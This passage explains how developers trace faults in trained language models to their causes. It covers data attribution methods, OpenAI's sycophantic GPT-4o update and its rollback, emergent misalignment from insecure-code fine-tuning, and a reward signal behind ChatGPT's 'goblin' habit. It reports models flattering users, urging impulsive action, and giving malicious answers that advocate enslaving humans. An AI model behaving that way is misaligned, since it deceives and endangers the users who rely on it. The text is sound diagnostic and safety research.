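Attribution is harder when many training documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on documents stating invented facts, which the model could not have learned elsewhere. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one stated each fact, but it found fewer than 10% of the right documents when 50 did. The success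 rate of a second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct token, then

gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p / (1 − p))

After training, the network may assign a probability of 0.99 to the token that states the fact. The factor 1 − p is then 0.01, so the most relevant token hardly counts and the rest of the document outweighs it. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

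The most accurate method so far also requires a great deal of computation. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the random seed and the order of the examples, so that each dataset produces exactly one network. This lets them compute each training example's influence exactly by working backwards through every training step. To test the method, they removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, and retrained it. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

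Each of these backward passes takes about as much computation as training the model and explains only one output, according to Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They reduce the computation by combining several outputs in one pass, and have tested this on a language model with 92 million weights.

Deleting or reweighting influential examples may do little to repair a fault, even when the examples are well chosen. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make four language models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight in training had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in these examples as refusals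 worked much better, and better than rewriting random examples in the same way.

But rewriting a training example changes what the network learns from it, so a rewrite that fixes the fault doesn't show that the original example caused it. The same is true of edits to a network's weights.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the explanation to a good postmortem of a service outage, but for "an AI personality bug".

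OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so the company had a written standard for judging the behaviour. But none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The model did well in the tests OpenAI ran and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Staff then monitored usage and users' feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong.

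The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, the model's memory and more recent data. OpenAI had trained the model partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, it said more broadly that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings had probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory also made it worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

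OpenAI calls this an "early assessment" and says only that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. It had evaluated the changes separately before combining them, and each had seemed beneficial. It does not report retraining the model with one change left out, which would have tested whether the sycophancy depended on that change.

Training changes that are harmless individually can cause a failure when combined. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 2 points higher than a flattering one. Adding a signal based on users' ratings, which scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher, still leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.5. A separate change reduces the main signal's gap from 2 points to 1, which alone would also leave the honest answer ahead. With both changes, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.5.

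Testing every combination of three changes would take eight training runs, and ten changes would take 1,024. Delta debugging could reduce the number of combinations tested, but each test would still require a training run. Reinforcement learning makes tracing faults harder because the model later trains on its own answers. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that a single change can then alter all the data that follow.

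Even a full set of runs would not settle which change was the defect, since dropping either one in the example removes the failure.

OpenAI could fix the problem without answering any of these questions. Late on Sunday it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It still had the old weights and only needed to know that the old version behaved acceptably. But a rollback also discards any improvements in the update, so developers need some diagnosis before they can safely bring them back.

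### Harmful behaviour from insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that training data can cause faults that seem unrelated to its content. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

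They also tried two comparison datasets, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. As with Ko's web application, the purpose of the security holes made the difference. An engineer who inspected only the code in the answers could not tell the harmful dataset from the educational one.

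In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had a language model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. When they fine-tuned the models on good advice in the same subjects instead, at most one answer in 240 was misaligned.

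Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. From about 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and tested them by steering. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on text in the voice of morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

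Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during the main phase of training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with everything else those characters tend to say. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with evidence that the relevant direction in the activations exists before any fine-tuning.

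If so, part of the cause lies in the original training text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated such features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A document can therefore activate a feature strongly without reliably causing the fault. The researchers also had to search a public collection of text, because the four models' training data are secret.

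The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the model that had learned from insecure code for another 35 steps, using four examples of secure code per step, and only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly simple case. They already knew the fault, could provoke it easily, and only had to explain the effects of brief fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

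### Comparing versions of a model

Programmers use bisection to find the change that introduced a bug. Developers of language models can do something similar, because they keep earlier releases and *checkpoints*, copies of the weights from different moments in training. Testing a saved version takes little compute, since it only involves running it on some prompts.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word rose by 175%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and investigators noticed that the word appeared mostly in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins, so a Nerdy answer was about 78 times as likely as any other to mention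 one.

The investigators then took answers that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words. They also tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training and found that their use grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions.

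This is strong evidence that the reward signal was a cause, although OpenAI does not report training a model without the signal but otherwise the same. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of later training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often, although OpenAI never gave it the Nerdy personality. Its fine-tuning data included many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI explains that developers reuse models' answers as training data, so a habit can pass from one model to the next. Reversing the original change is then not enough to remove the habit.

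Bisection also works best when a failure appears suddenly, but a network's behaviour often changes gradually. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with 5% bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The first checkpoint that visibly misbehaves may therefore come well after the training that started the problem.

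Finding the version that introduced a fault may not reveal much about its cause. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was known, but it combined many changes. A programmer can usually undo one change and rebuild the program quickly, but leaving out one training choice means repeating all the training that came after it.

Random variation may make a single repeat of training insufficient. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and leaving out one reward signal would lower the average to 18%. If the share varies between otherwise identical training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a single run without the signal could easily produce more flattery than a single run with it. Developers would need about 18 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1 percentage point, half the size of the effect. They could instead fix the random seed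 and the order of the data, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, but the result would then apply only to that run.
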